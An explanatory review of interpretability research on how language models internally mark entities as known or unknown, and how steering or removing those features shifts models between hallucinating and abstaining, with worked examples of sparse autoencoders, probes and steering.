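# Entity recognition and default abstention: the circuits behind some hallucinated answers

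## Hallucination, abstention and how features are read from a model

A hallucination is a fluent, confident answer from a large language model that is false or that the model has no knowledge to support. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Since 2024, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, have found internal signals that mark whether a name is familiar to a model, and have shown that these signals influence whether it hallucinates or abstains.

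A language model can seem inconsistent about when it makes up an answer and when it declines to give one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model answered pickleball, although it had no information about anyone of that name. Asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. But when asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. In these chat examples, the model made up an answer only about the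 person whose name it recognised.

A model can respond to a factual question with a correct answer, an abstention or a hallucination. Graders usually classify replies by comparing them with a reference answer, so they count a lucky guess as correct even though it is a hallucination by the definition above. This will sometimes happen with questions about sports, because there are only so many sports to guess from. Abstention also differs from refusing a harmful request, which a model may do even when it has all the relevant facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call abstention "knowledge refusal" in *Do I Know This Entity?*.

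Models also make mistakes by repeating errors and outdated facts from their training data, or by misreporting documents that a user has supplied. In those cases the model has something to work from, and the error comes from the material or from how the model processes it. The mechanism discussed here concerns questions whose answers the model lacks. Ferrando and colleagues focused on questions about particular films, cities, songs and basketball players, because one can check fairly cleanly whether a model has any facts about a named thing.

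The two Batkin replies came from the same network. Developers first create a base model by training it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to act as an assistant, which makes it a chat model. Lindsey and colleagues got the pickleball answer by leaving out the Human/Assistant layout that marks a conversation, so Haiku behaved like a base model although it wasn't one. The guess is a reasonable continuation of the text because a sentence that starts that way nearly always ends with a sport.

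### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design in the way that most interpretability work now uses. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer leaves the vector in place and adds to it:

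new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Later layers get all their information about a token, and about the text before it, from these streams.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. Heads in these models cannot use later positions, so the stream at "Michael" contains no information from a "Jordan" that follows.

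The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a first matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. One can think of each neuron as a pattern detector with its own fixed vector. The better the input matches the pattern, the more of that vector the neuron adds to the stream.

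After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Since every component only adds to the stream, and the last step is linear apart from a rescaling, the logit of "basketball" is a sum of direct contributions from individual heads and MLPs, some positive and some negative. When Lindsey and colleagues write that one pathway in Haiku "outvoted" another, they are referring to this sum.

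### How a model recalls a fact

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, a paper of August 2026, uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" as an idealised example of recall. In the standard account, an attention head first assembles the name by carrying information from "Michael" to "Jordan", the first position where both halves are available. The MLPs in the early layers then add attributes of that particular person, such as basketball and Chicago, to the residual stream at "Jordan". Heads in later layers carry the attribute that the prompt calls for to the last token of the prompt, where it raises the logit of "basketball".

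Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The study tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly, and blocked attention between positions in the prompt. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The probability fell by 35–45% when the last position couldn't attend to the other words, and this effect appeared at earlier layers. The relation ("plays the sport of") therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt before the facts about the subject do.

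Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores partway through the network to see what information it contained. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP outputs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

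In the last step, the attention heads select one attribute from many. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the answer was the top token in the output of some attention layer at the final position, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. The answer's average rank in the subject's own stream was about 1,000, so copying the top entry from that stream would not have given the right result.

This is good evidence for the outline and weaker evidence for the detail. About a third of the queries showed no such event in any attention layer, and reading a mid-network vector as vocabulary scores is only an approximation, especially in early layers. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue that several independent mechanisms each contribute to the right answer, and that no single one accounts for it. The more important limit here is that Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model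 answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall and leaves open what fills the residual stream at "Batkin".

The outline carries over to newer models, with an exception. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to find a similar circuit in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The method needs two runs of the model. In the clean run, the prompt contains a name the model has facts about. In the corrupted run, the researchers swap in an unfamiliar name or add noise to the name's vectors, which makes the right answer unlikely. They then copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the patched activation has an effect of 0.40.

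Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied the noise version to 17 models. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, the largest effects were in the early MLPs, as expected. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, they were in the early attention layers. A follow-up test that should have removed the attention effect barely reduced it, and the two kinds of evidence agreed only after Choe and colleagues zeroed whole blocks of five layers. The four models they report in detail have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how widely the exception applies. The exception concerns which component supplies the attributes, since Qwen's early attention still acts at the last token of the name.

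### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in the residual stream, or a unit elsewhere in the network, that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning basketball. The usual reason for not treating single neurons as features is that many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). A standard example is a neuron in an image model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property across many of them.

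A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a residual-stream vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent, with an activation (how strongly it is present) and a direction. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used, the encoder computes the activations:

a(x) = JumpReLU(xE + b)

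Here E is a matrix of weights and b a vector of offsets. JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = a(x)D + c

Each row of D is the direction of one latent, and c is another offset. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the latents that are active and charges λ for each.

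A toy example shows how a slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses fewer latents can have a lower loss than an exact one. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, all offsets are zero and every threshold is 4.5. For x = (3.08, 3.94), the encoder's raw scores are 3.08, 3.94 and 0.6 × 3.08 + 0.8 × 3.94 = 5. Only the third passes the threshold, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This misses x by 0.08 and 0.06, a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Using the first two latents instead would reconstruct x exactly, but the loss would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

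Training an SAE does not assign meanings to its latents. Researchers infer the meanings afterwards, by reading passages on which a latent is active or by comparing its activity on two sets of prompts. Ferrando and colleagues used such a comparison to find latents that separate known entities from unknown ones. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it imitates the computation of the MLP layers instead of reconstructing a single vector.

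Researchers now disagree about whether these dictionaries are needed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Readable neurons can still be numerous, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly intact.

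### Probes, ablation and steering

Researchers often already have a property in mind and want to know whether the model's activations encode it. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. A linear probe learns a vector w and an offset b, and scores each activation x as w·x + b. A high score might predict that the model's next answer will be wrong.

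Researchers commonly report how well such a score works as an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it does not supply a cut-off for raising an alarm. It also does not depend on how common hallucinations are.

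A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is separate from the model and has its own weights. Suppose the residual stream varies along w with the familiarity of a name, but no later head or MLP, nor the final matrix, reads anything along w. The probe would be perfectly accurate, but erasing that component would leave every logit unchanged. A probe trained on "known" against "unknown" names may also have learned some other difference between famous and obscure names, such as how common their tokens are.

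To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch the output. One way is ablation, which removes part of the computation. A researcher can zero the output of a head or an MLP, as Geva and colleagues did, or remove a single direction d of unit length from the stream by replacing x with x − (x·d)d. In the toy case, removing the third direction leaves (0.08, −0.06), which is almost nothing. Ferrando and colleagues also removed a direction permanently by editing the weights. They replaced every matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − Wdᵀd, where d is a row vector, so that no component can write along d. If the behaviour changes after an ablation, the model was relying on what was removed, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because another component may be supplying the same information.

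Steering adds something instead:

x → x + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. For an SAE latent, d is its row of the decoder, so steering means turning that latent's activation up or down by hand. If steering changes answers about an unknown player from "I don't know" to an invented birthplace, the direction can affect abstention. This doesn't show that it ordinarily does, particularly when α is large, because strong steering can affect more than its target. The toy dictionary has this problem. Steering x by 2 along the third direction gives (4.28, 5.54) and raises the third latent from 5 to 7, as intended, but it also raises the second latent's score to 5.54, which is over its threshold, so that latent switches on too. Ferrando and colleagues therefore compare their steering results with runs that used randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength.

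## Features that mark an entity as known or unknown

To find latents that distinguish names known to a model from unknown ones, researchers first need examples of both. Fame is a poor guide, because a small model may have learned nothing about a fairly well-known film. Ferrando and colleagues instead asked the models questions about the names and sorted the names by the answers. They posted their paper in November 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

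### Sorting names by what the model can answer

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, the public database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. They also collected some facts about each. These were the birthplace, birth date and teams for a player, and six facts for a film, including the director, cast and running time. They turned each fact into a prompt, had Gemma 2 supply the answer, and counted an answer as correct if it nearly matched the recorded one.

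Ferrando and colleagues classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer. A single right answer could easily be a guess, since a city's name often suggests its country.

A model can also get two answers right by guessing, and the threshold varies by type. A player needs two correct answers out of three, while a film needs two out of six. A model may also know plenty about a film but none of the six facts in the quiz, so the film is wrongly labeled unknown. Ferrando and colleagues accept some wrong labels because they only needed two groups that differ reasonably well. Every entity in the dataset is real, including the players and towns the model failed on, so the search for latents didn't depend on invented names.

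### Choosing the latents

For the SAEs, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B). Half of the entities served for the search, and the rest for tuning and testing. Ferrando and colleagues recorded which latents fired at the last token of each name, and gave every latent two separation scores:

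known score = share of known entities it fires on − share of unknown entities it fires on

unknown score = share of unknown entities it fires on − share of known entities it fires on

Any activation above zero counts as firing. A latent that fires on 70% of known players and 5% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.65 for players. A latent that fires on every basketball player, known or unknown, scores 0, so the score filters out latents that respond only to a topic.

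A high score for players could still come from something peculiar to basketball. A latent for NBA stars, for example, might separate known players from unknown ones very well and be useless for cities. Ferrando and colleagues therefore computed the scores separately for the four types and judged each latent by its lowest one. In symbols, with j running over all the latents in all the layers and t over the types:

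known entity latent = argmax_j min_t (known score of j on t)

They chose the unknown entity latent in the same way, using the unknown scores.

The following invented numbers show why they took the minimum. Suppose two latents have these known scores:

| Latent | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

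Latent A has the higher mean score and is clearly the better detector for players, films and songs. But it hardly separates known cities from unknown ones, so it probably responds to something like celebrity or entertainment. Latent B is worse on the first three types but works on all four, so it has the higher minimum score. A latent can only have a high minimum if it responds to something common to all four types.

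One more filter removed latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Without it, the selection might have included latents active on much of ordinary writing.

### What the latents respond to

In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then stay roughly level. The worst-case scores also rise towards the middle of the network. Earlier layers have latents that separate known names from unknown ones, but these are less accurate and more specific to one type of entity. Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B show a similar pattern. For Llama, Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs that another group had trained.

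The depth alone is weak evidence that a model has to look up a name before it can register whether the lookup succeeded. It fits that explanation because the early MLPs usually add a subject's attributes to the residual stream. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a name had occurred in its pretraining data, and these also worked best just before the middle layers. A model can have seen a name without having learned facts about the entity, but both properties seem to become readable at about the same depth.

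The top known latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on Michael Jordan, San Francisco, "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown latent fires on "Michael Joordan", a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested both latents on model-written sentences about kinds of entity absent from the dataset, such as companies, phone apps, landmarks and made-up fantasy kingdoms, and judged the latents to be highly general. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the latents behave this way.

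A more systematic check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The first two columns below give the published figures, and the last was calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Known latent fires | Unknown latent fires | Neither fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | at least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | at least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | at least 10.6% |

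In all three models, the unknown latent fires more often than the known one, as it should. In Gemma 2 2B, however, it fires on just over half of the songs, and neither latent fires on about two in five. The titles may explain some of this, because a new song can share its name with an old one, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge a possible overlap with the training data. Even so, it is weak evidence that the model knows a song if the unknown latent does not fire on its title.

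### Rare words, predictable names and misspellings

Odd spelling could explain why the latents respond to "Michael Joordan", but not why they respond to "Wilson Brown" or "Turquoise Submarine", which are spelled normally. The film titles "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" are a better example, because they end in the same two words and the latents are computed from the residual stream at the last one. A latent that responded only to the token at that position would fire equally on both titles, so any difference in firing must come from information that attention carried forward from the number.

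A more serious alternative explanation is that the known latent might fire when the last token of a name was easy to predict. For example, a model that has often read "Yellow Submarine" assigns a high probability to "Submarine" after "Yellow". Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text by comparing the latent's activation on each token with the probability the model had assigned to that token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known latent and 0.000 for the unknown one, and they describe the correlations as negligible across all three models.

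That conclusion is too strong for the known latent. It fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and a signal this rare can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all of them. If one treats the latent as simply on or off, the correlation is

r = (gap between the two average probabilities, in standard deviations) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which it fires. With p = 0.006, the square root is about 0.077, so a gap of a whole standard deviation would give a correlation of just 0.077. The observed 0.067 corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The known latent in Gemma 2 2B therefore does seem to fire on tokens that the model found easy to predict. This may be harmless, because a model that knows a name will also be good at predicting how it ends, but the test doesn't rule the alternative out. The unknown latent comes out of the same calculation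 well, with a gap close to zero.

Two later studies measured the contribution of spelling more directly, though they used probes and other summaries of activations at the end of the question instead of SAE latents. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of the Polish model Bielik on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. With the invented names excluded, linear probes separated famous athletes from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size. The number of tokens in the name alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 with one of the two tokenizers and 0.52 with the other.

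The probes scored 0.82 to 0.91 at separating obscure athletes from invented ones. A pure measure of familiarity should score about 0.5, because the models almost certainly know nothing useful about either group. The activations must also reflect something else about the invented names, perhaps that they are less plausible as Polish names. Brzezinka treats this effect as an upper bound on what spelling and plausibility contribute, and notes that it could also include some real familiarity with parts of the names.

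Some studies borrow the method but replace the quiz with made-up names. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reuses recognition latents to make a model forget chosen entities. Its known set contains famous names such as Harry Potter, and its unknown set contains generated names such as "Jaime Vasquez". Latents that separate these sets may partly be separating real names from invented ones. The original selection is less exposed to this problem because both of its groups contained real entities.

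In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity. In each of seven models, they used varied prompts about 200 popular entities and picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at each entity's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. When they reversed the sign of the Barack Obama neuron's activation and tripled its size, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump was almost unchanged.

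Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and aliases, acronyms and names in other languages gave similar results in the cases Yona and colleagues tried. Qwen, at least, can often identify the right person from a misspelled name. If Gemma 2 can too, it may have the facts about "Michael Joordan" available even though its unknown latent fires on the name. Asking Gemma which sport Michael Joordan plays would be a simple first test. The comparison is loose because Qwen and Gemma are different model families, and the causal evidence was much weaker in the other six models in the study. Firing on "Joordan" is also not obviously a mistake, since the name could belong to somebody else.

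### Familiarity without the facts

It is hard to tell whether the latents track having facts about an entity or only having seen its name often. The labelling rule favours the first reading because it is based on correct answers, not popularity. But the players a model can answer questions about are mostly the ones it has read about most, so a latent that tracked only name frequency would also get a high separation score. It would work across types too, since films and cities can also be common or rare in training text. The cross-type result therefore rules out explanations specific to basketball or cinema, but not this one.

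Songs released after the training cutoff also can't show whether the latents track exposure to an entity or knowledge of facts about it. The model was trained on neither the songs nor facts about them, so both readings predict that the unknown latent will fire. The songs are evidence against a simpler idea, that the latents track fame in the outside world, because a hit released after the cutoff is famous but absent from the training data.

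Separating familiarity from knowledge requires names that appear often in a model's training data but about which it can recall few facts. Such names seem to be common. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an entity's prominence, measured by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, helped models name the entity much more than it helped them recall dates. The paper suggests that each fact has to appear often enough itself, and that the entity's general visibility adds little. Similarly, in *LMEnt* (2025), a model's accuracy correlated more closely with the number of training passages containing both a question's subject and its answer than with the subject's Wikipedia page views.

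Models still give many wrong answers about popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. The model correctly recalled the fact in 5% of cases in the least-viewed group and 52% in the most-viewed, so nearly half of its answers about the most popular subjects were hallucinations.

The Bielik study measured familiarity and accuracy on the same people. Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each of 42 famous athletes and had another model grade them. Under the more lenient of two marking schemes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave five acceptable answers for only 6 of the athletes, and the larger models did so for 16, 24 and 33. A typical error credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Yet at every model size, a probe could separate the famous athletes from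 invented ones almost perfectly. The small model's internal state clearly marked Lewandowski's name as familiar, but this was little help in predicting whether its next sentence about him would be true.

Brzezinka also looked for a signal that would separate right answers from wrong ones among the famous athletes, with inconsistent results. A probe on the largest model scored 0.93, but a probe on the smallest model, where the comparison was most evenly balanced, scored 0.58, which was lower than its score on shuffled labels. Both figures are weak evidence because they come from only 42 athletes.

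Those comparisons used entities at the extremes of fame. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) also tested entities in between, using 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained a probe on each of twelve models, including the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3, to distinguish the most popular entities from the invented ones, then checked whether the probe's score also ranked the real entities by popularity. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, reached 0.57 for the largest Bielik model but was at most 0.11 for the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models.

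Part of the difference comes from the models' training data. The PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text. After this training, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in another based on a Mistral model. The architecture, tokenizer and names stayed the same, so the spelling of the names can't explain the change. This is some of the best evidence that such scores depend on a model's training and not just on the words.

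For Gemma 4 and Qwen3, probes separated real names from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86 for the largest models, but hardly distinguished famous names from forgotten ones. A classifier that saw only short runs of letters in the names, without access to any model, reached 0.79. In models that know little about Polish culture, a "familiarity" probe may therefore be measuring to a considerable extent whether something looks like a real Polish name. Tests of recognition features in a new model should check that the features rank real entities by how well known they are, as well as reject fake ones.

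The graded scores are somewhat related to knowledge. In the largest Bielik model, the share of correct answers rose from 6% at the lowest level of popularity to 68% at the highest. The familiarity score also helped to predict the model's errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type, so it carries some information that popularity alone doesn't. But the score applies to the entity as a whole, and Brzezinka cautions that a model can register that something exists and still have no usable facts about it.

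A recognition latent has the same limitation, partly because of its position in the prompt. In "Michael Jordan was born in", the last token of the name comes before the words that specify which fact is wanted. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Jordan" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his birthplace or his shoe size. At best, the latent can indicate that the model has learned something about Jordan.

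Many entities fall between known and unknown. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset of footballers, films, cities and songs and labelled individual facts. Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and missed at least one other for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities, just over half. The rule that Ferrando and colleagues used would discard some of these entities and label those with at least two right answers as known. If a known-entity latent fires on one of these partly known entities that is labelled as known, it matches the label but does not indicate that the model lacks some of the facts.

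Tamoyan and colleagues looked for a signal about the particular fact by training probes at the end of the prompt, after the model had read both the name and the relation. The probes separated known facts from forgotten ones with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both sizes of Gemma 2. But the labels used generous criteria. A fact counted as known if most of the tokens in the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. A model can rank the right name 300th and still give a wrong answer, so the AUROC does not show that the probes can predict mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues also treated predicting wrong answers as a separate problem, and searched for a different latent to do it.

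## What happens when recognition features are turned up or removed

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the two recognition latents affect what a model writes. They turned the latents up, deleted the unknown latent's direction from the model's weights, and counted how often the model abstained.

### Steering and removal

These tests used the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. The latents came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, so they might have had no effect in the chat model.

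The prompts were questions such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", with 100 about unknown entities of each type. A reply counted as an abstention if it contained one of several stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. Ferrando and colleagues steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They chose a strength α between 400 and 550 using a separate set of questions, and used ten random latents for the control runs.

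Without steering, Gemma 2 2B abstained on some questions of every type. With the unknown latent turned up, it abstained on nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known latent lowered the abstention rate only slightly, but it did change some replies. For example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about the non-existent player Wilson Brown, while the steered model made up an answer.

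Ferrando and colleagues also print replies to one question at many strengths. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, and at α = 100 it answered only "Germany". At 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used for the main experiment, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, although his name comes from a dataset of basketball players. From 700 upwards, most replies begin with stray characters or garbled words. In this example, abstention starts at 200, half the lowest strength used in the main experiment, and the text begins to break down not far above the highest.

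The other intervention permanently edited the weights, replacing each matrix W that writes into the stream with W − Wdᵀd, where d is the unknown latent's direction. Each row w of W is a vector that W can add to the stream. The product w·d measures how far w points along d, and the edit subtracts that much of d from w. For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (4, 2), then w·d = 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, and the new row is (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). Its product with d is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. Everything W writes is a weighted sum of its rows, so the edited matrix can't write anything along d, whatever the prompt. After this edit, Gemma 2 2B abstained much less often on unknown entities.

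Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern with smaller effects. Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on most questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked it about known ones. Turning up its unknown latent raised abstention, and removing that latent's direction lowered it. Turning up its known latent didn't lower abstention.

### Attention to the name

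Recognition might also affect whether the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that carry a name's attributes to the end of the prompt include L18H5 (head 5 of layer 18) and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes the team names "Clippers" and "Raptors", and L20H3 promotes "NBA". For the song "Boombastic", both promote "reggae". Both heads attend more to the name when the entity is known.

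The arithmetic of attention explains how a recognition latent could cause this. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a query q, computed at the current position, with a key k, computed from the residual stream x at the earlier one:

score = q·k / √m, where k = xW_K

Ignoring a rescaling that the model applies first, adding αd to the stream at the name changes the name's attention score by α(q·dW_K)/√m, where m is the number of entries in each of the query and key vectors and W_K is a matrix of weights. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. If the change is negative for the unknown latent, turning the latent up makes the head attend less to the name, and fewer of the name's attributes reach the end of the prompt.

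Ferrando and colleagues measured this on prompts like those in the original quiz. They turned up the unknown latent on known names and the known latent on unknown names, then compared the average change in attention with the change from each of ten random latents. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the recognition latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

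| Model | Known latent raised attention | Unknown latent lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the top unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B, though the second-best passed nine of ten tests. These tests used α = 100 for the Gemma models and 20 for Llama, so the objection that the effects come merely from strong steering applies less to them than to the abstention results.

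It is less clear that the change in attention causes the abstention. The two experiments used different prompts and very different steering strengths, and Ferrando and colleagues didn't test whether one effect depends on the other. In the Barnhorst example, the model still answered at α = 100. One could test the link by steering with the unknown latent while holding the attention of heads like L18H5 at its normal level. If the model still abstained, the latent would have to be affecting abstention by some other route.

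Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether steering changes what the model reports about its own knowledge. They asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", varying the name and entity type, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Steering with the unknown latent reduced this difference for known names, and steering with the known latent increased it for unknown names, but the effects were small. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities, so its answer was already a poor guide to its knowledge. The 9B model behaved similarly.

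### Whether the pushes were too large

The main objection to the abstention results is the size of the intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, the steering coefficient α of 400 to 550 is about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. Other steering studies use smaller interventions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests strengths up to the vector's full length, and *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article on steering with SAEs, finds that the best strength is around half the typical activation size at a layer. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) examines, steering by one full vector length would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data.

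A push this large also weakens everything else in the stream, because transformers like Gemma rescale the stream vector to a standard length before each attention or MLP block. Suppose the stream has length 1 and the push has length 2 and is roughly perpendicular to it. Their sum has length √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, so rescaling reduces the original contents, including any facts about the entity, to 1/2.24, or about 45%, of their usual strength. This weakening alone might make a model abstain.

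Steering one feature also affects others. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Steer* that steering one latent by α pushes another by about αc, where c is the cosine similarity between their directions. With α = 400, a latent with a similarity of only 0.1 gets a push of about 40. Khan and colleagues steered features related to refusing harmful requests, mostly in Gemma 2, and found that features with many close neighbours tended to need a smaller push to change the model's behaviour. They suggest that the neighbours contribute to the change.

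Random latents are a good control for the weakening effect, since adding one at the same size weakens the residual stream's existing contents just as much. If the unknown latent produces abstention and random latents don't, its direction must matter. But this control can't show that the latent has the same effect at the values it normally takes. The comparison is also hard to interpret if adding random latents garbles the text, because a garbled reply contains no stock abstention phrase, so it counts as an answer.

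Brzezinka dealt with the last problem by counting broken replies separately in a steering experiment on Gemma 4 12B. Brzezinka took the average difference between the activations for well-known athletes and those for obscure or invented ones, and added this direction at every position in one layer, including the tokens of the reply. A push towards "familiar" of about 13% of the stream's length cut abstention on the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies for them. A push of about 39% in the other direction raised abstention on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. None of these replies failed the checks for broken text, whereas random directions of the same size often reduced replies to nonsense and never produced an abstention. The experiment tested the same athletes used to compute the direction, 42 in each group, so the figures may be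 somewhat inflated. Still, they show that a push smaller than the stream's own length can control abstention.

Having a larger effect than random features also doesn't establish what a set of features is for. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) found a similar recognition latent in Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it did not make the model's abstentions better match its knowledge. Ablating 200 latents together had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random ones, but it only made the model confabulate more. When another model graded the replies, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to zero.

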